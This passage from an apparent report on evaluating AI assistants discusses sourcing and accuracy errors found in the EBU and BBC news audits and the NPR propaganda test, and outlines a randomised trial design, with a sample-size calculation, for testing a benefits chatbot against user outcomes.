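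Much of Gemini's sourcing problem was missing rather than bad evidence. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It often attributed information to a broadcaster, with phrases like "according to", but linked to a different source. The journalists had begun each question by asking it to use their own organisation's sources where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to that wording without using the sources. Ordinary users rarely add such a request, so they might see fewer of these mismatches.

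Accuracy and sourcing also changed differently over time. BBC journalists had graded the same assistants on answers from December 2024. By mid-2025, the share of Gemini's answers with significant accuracy problems had fallen from 46% to 25%, while the share with sourcing problems stayed at about 47%. ChatGPT and Perplexity improved on sourcing but not on accuracy. The second round had only about 60 BBC answers per assistant, and the first had used paid versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity, so the specific changes may not be reliable.

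### Errors without the passages behind them

The study saved the text of each answer and the addresses of its sources, but not what each assistant retrieved, so its data can't show which part of a system failed.

In late May 2025, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Pope Francis was the current pope, more than a month after his death. One of its links led to Wikipedia's page about Yle, which doesn't mention the pope. The search may have returned an old article that ChatGPT repeated faithfully but cited wrongly. It may have returned nothing useful, so ChatGPT answered from training. Or it may have returned a current article that ChatGPT ignored. The first two explanations call for a better retriever and the third for a better generator, but the saved answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

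The source of some errors is easier to trace. Copilot gave the BBC an answer that described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford and cited an article from 2006, so an outdated source was clearly involved. Journalists marked 288 of the 464 answers with significant factual errors as misreporting cited content from the journalists' own organisations, which suggests that misreading was common. DW reports a similar problem in the first BBC study, where almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. However, an assistant may have read only an extract, or added the citation after writing the answer.

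A study like this can't test whether retrieval scores predict answer quality, because it has no retrieval scores. The cited pages can't substitute for them, because they leave out everything an assistant found but didn't cite. In the medical study, GPT-4o left about half of the relevant passages retrieved for it uncited.

Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures in July 2026. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a newer test, in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news claims, put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. Each question was based on a false story spread by China, Iran or Russia. One, for example, was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI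 chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and that the AI summaries above search results did worse. The summaries may have done worse because of poorer search results, a weaker model or different instructions to the model.

Correct facts may not make an answer good either. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement. The EBU results for Copilot fit this pattern, with relatively few sourcing problems but the most answers that lacked necessary context.

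### Offline scores and what happens to users

The medical, legal and news studies all grade answers, but none follows people who acted on them. Better answers may not lead to better decisions. Kim and colleagues cite a randomised study in which language models' help with diagnosis did not improve doctors' decisions as much as the quality of the models' own output would suggest. They call for prospective studies in the settings where people will use such systems.

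For a benefits chatbot, such a study could randomly assign users to one of two retrievers, with the same generator and instructions. Before the trial, the agency would compute its usual retrieval and faithfulness scores for both versions on a sample of real questions. During the trial, it would save the exact passages included in each prompt. Benefits experts would grade a random sample of answers without knowing the scores or which retriever was used. With users' consent, the agency would also check whether those entitled to Carer's Allowance later claimed it.

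Complaints would be a poor substitute for that last step. The carer who reads that she earns too much at £200 a week has no reason to complain, because she doesn't know the answer is wrong, while a user who is correctly told she can't claim might well complain. An agency that counted only complaints could therefore prefer the version that makes errors people don't notice.

The trial would also have to be large. To detect a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

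$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

users. For GPT-4o's factuality rates of 68% and 62%, that is about 990 users in each group. Having experts grade both versions' answers to the same questions would take fewer questions, but it wouldn't show what users did next.

One trial would show whether a particular change helped, but not whether the offline score predicts such results in general, because it would yield only one pairing of a gain in the score with a gain for users. Testing the score takes a series of trials with different changes, including some that the score predicts will do harm. Even with 15 trials, a correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.81.
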